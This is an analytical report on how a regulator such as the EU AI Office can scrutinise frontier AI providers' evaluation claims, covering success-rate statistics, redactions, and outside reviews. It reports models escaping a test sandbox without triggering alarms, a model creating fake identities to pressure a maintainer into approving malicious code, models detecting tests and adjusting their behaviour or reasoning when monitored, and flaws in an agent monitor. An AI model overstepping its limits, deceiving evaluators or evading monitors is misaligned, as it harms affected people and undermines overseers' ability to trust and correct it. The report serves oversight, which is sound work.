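A test result can change a great deal depending on whether refusals are counted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. According to 高, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Including them lowers the share to about 16%. A company could accurately publish either figure, but the lower one is reassuring only if the model would also refuse in real use.

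Better tests can justify a better threshold, so a changed threshold isn't necessarily suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in its table of contents. A request could establish whether Anthropic already had the new models' results when it changed the thresholds.

To examine the approval, the AI Office can start with whoever the company's Framework names as owner of the risk and ask for the documents that person received before signing. The Code also provides a basis for questions about dissent. As the European Commission notes, Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. It is hard to judge whether they do so without knowing what happened to people who objected.

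### A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts

Suppose a provider reports in a system card that its model broke into a test server in 5% of attempts, and concludes that the model's hacking ability is low. An attacker can try more than once. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

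| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The company could therefore describe the same model as failing 95% of the time or as almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts.

Which description is more useful depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try 50 times and see which one worked. Someone attacking a bank's live network may be locked out after three attempts. A novice who gets 50 different recipes for a toxin may have no way to tell which one is right.

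It also matters whether 5% is the success rate for one task or an average over many. Suppose a model averages 5% on a test of 200 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on each task, it would solve about 185 of them given 50 attempts at each. If it always solves the same ten and never solves the others, it would still solve only ten.

The AI Office could separate these possibilities with five questions:

| Question | Possible answer | What it would imply |
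|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did the model make at each task, and how many succeeded? | 50 of 1,000 at this task | The rate is well established. The chance of success within 50 attempts is roughly 85% to 97%. |
| | 1 of 20 at this task | The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so the test was too small to show that the risk is low. |
| | One attempt at each of 200 tasks, with ten solved | Nobody can tell how much repetition would help. |
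| Did every attempt start afresh, with working tools? | Yes | The formula is a reasonable guide. |
| | No, the model kept notes from earlier attempts | The attempts weren't independent, and a persistent attacker might do better than the formula suggests. |
| | No, a tool failed in some runs | The score probably understates the model's ability. |
| Which result did you compare with your risk threshold? | The rate for one attempt | The company may have underestimated a patient attacker, unless it can explain why attackers would get only one attempt. |
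| | The rate for 50 attempts | The company took repetition into account. |
| When did you choose that measure? | Before the test | The results can't have influenced the choice. |
| | After the test | The company may have picked the more flattering number, so its earlier drafts are worth requesting. |
| How many attempts did you assume an attacker could afford? | A number, with an estimate of the cost | The AI Office can check it against the price of using the model. |
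| | We didn't consider this | The assessment has a gap, whatever the score was. |

A provider might also answer that it no longer has the logs. In that case, it can't support the 5% figure either.

A test by AISI shows why the number of runs matters. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. For instance, it created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

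At that rate, a company that ran the test once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The Code's minimum of five random samples per evaluation would do better, but five samples drawn from those 43 runs would still miss all nine about 29% of the time. For rare behaviour, the AI Office should ask for the full count and every flagged run.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested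 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. A request for the full report and the calculation behind that sentence would have revealed both.

METR also did its own study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

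Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier system card had put the figure at about 1.7. From the public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace, but data on newer, unreleased models made that explanation less plausible.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's conclusions but states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

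Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

This study is a fairly good guide to what an Article 91 request could achieve, because METR worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself. The Commission couldn't compel interviews, but a provider that refused its requests would risk a fine, whereas Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR. The Commission would also be entitled to the kind of trade secrets that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers, though the public still wouldn't see them.

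The gap may differ between companies. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and a company that refuses might have more to hide or might just not want outside reviewers. Even with this access, METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. An official with the same documents should expect to remain uncertain too.

### Models that suspect a test

A test score is harder to interpret if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. AISI has been tracking this behaviour as part of its work on whether monitors can catch models that misbehave. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch such models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

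高 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor.

A model that wonders whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether it does. A reviewer using tools that read the model's internal states found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The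 post also criticises the card for incomplete results and confusing wording about how common this awareness is.

That criticism concerns one card, from a company that measures the problem and publishes a figure, so it doesn't show how completely developers in general report their evaluations. But it does suggest a question for the AI Office to ask providers: did you run the same test with and without the clues that reveal it as a test, and what changed?

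If the model behaved equally well in both versions, the published result deserves more trust, provided that the model did not detect that the disguised version was a test. If it behaved worse in the disguised version, the published result was too optimistic. A provider that never made the comparison can't say which is true. A provider might also answer that it can't build a test the model won't detect. That would be a good reason to give less weight to all its test results and ask for evidence from ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as running fixed tests.

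Some questions can't be answered through a request because nobody has made the necessary measurement. For example, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August assessment that models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes. A request can still establish that a company knew about this weakness and what it did about it.

### Checking a provider's own account

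According to Uuk, three policy organisations argued in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. This fairly describes Article 55. The provider tests its own model, estimates the risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable, and the Commission mostly reads about it afterwards.

A small office can't repeat every test on every model, so it has to rely on providers for some results, but it can check a sample. Reported computation is easier to check than test results, because officials can compare it with the provider's chips and training time. To check a test result, they need the original logs, somebody else who saw the test, or a new test.

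Employees are best placed to know about a test that the company left out of its answer. Suppose an employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that the safety team ran a biological test four times and kept only the lowest score. The Office could ask the provider for every run of that test, with dates, but it would do better to request this for all the biological tests, because a narrow question could reveal who reported it. If the provider lists only one run of the reported test, the Office has a contradiction to investigate. If it lists four, the Office can ask why the team kept only one score.

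An employee's report helps the Office decide where to look, but it isn't proof. The employee may have seen only part of the process, or the provider may have had a good reason to discard the other runs, such as a broken tool.

Outside evaluators have seen the tests and can sometimes contradict the company, but they depend on it for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study but accepted free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, so the Office may rely on the same experts who review the companies.

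Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it redacted nothing. When a contract gives a company such a right, outsiders can't know whether it has blocked other reviews. The AI Office can ask for a list of all outside reviews, including unpublished ones, and for the terms under which the reviewers worked.

METR also recorded that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, and could be asked for it in an information request.

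### When the AI Office has to test the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance once the information from its requests is insufficient. The Act doesn't define "insufficient", but a few situations would probably qualify:

- The provider's answers contradict its logs, or what an evaluator or employee has reported.
- The provider never ran an important test, or lost the results.
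- The provider's case depends on a safeguard that nobody outside the company has tried to break.

Documents help least with the last of these. A company can truthfully describe its monitoring system in detail without knowing that it has flaws. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the live system, but METR hasn't verified this, so confirming it would require another test.

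The Office wouldn't always need a large sample of attempts to test a provider's claim. Suppose a provider claims that its model succeeds at a hacking task in 1% of attempts. If the Office saw five successes in 50 attempts, the claim would be very hard to believe, since a true rate of 1% would produce five or more successes in only about one in 7,000 such tests. Confirming that the rate is low would take more attempts. If all 50 failed, a true rate of nearly 6% would still be plausible, and at that rate an attacker with 50 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

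A new test also can't show what the provider knew when it released the model. If the Office finds in December that a model released in March can break into servers, the provider may have been careless, or better tools may have become available since. The Office has to check the provider's records to find out which. Those records are better evidence than a new test of whether the provider assessed the danger properly, though testing is better for establishing whether the model is dangerous.

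Testing dangerous models has its own risks. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around the beginning of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists changes that include tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs its tests. The AI Office would need similar precautions before it ran a dangerous model. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

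The Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", which fall between reading documents and testing a model. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, much as METR did with Anthropic's records and staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to a workshop on these evaluations in January 2027. The workshop's questions include what evaluators should be able to see, when a provider may redact or delay their findings, and whether a report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions.

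It isn't clear that the Commission's right of access to a model extends to making a provider host outsiders in its offices for three months and let them talk to staff. So for now, embedded evaluations probably depend on the provider's consent.
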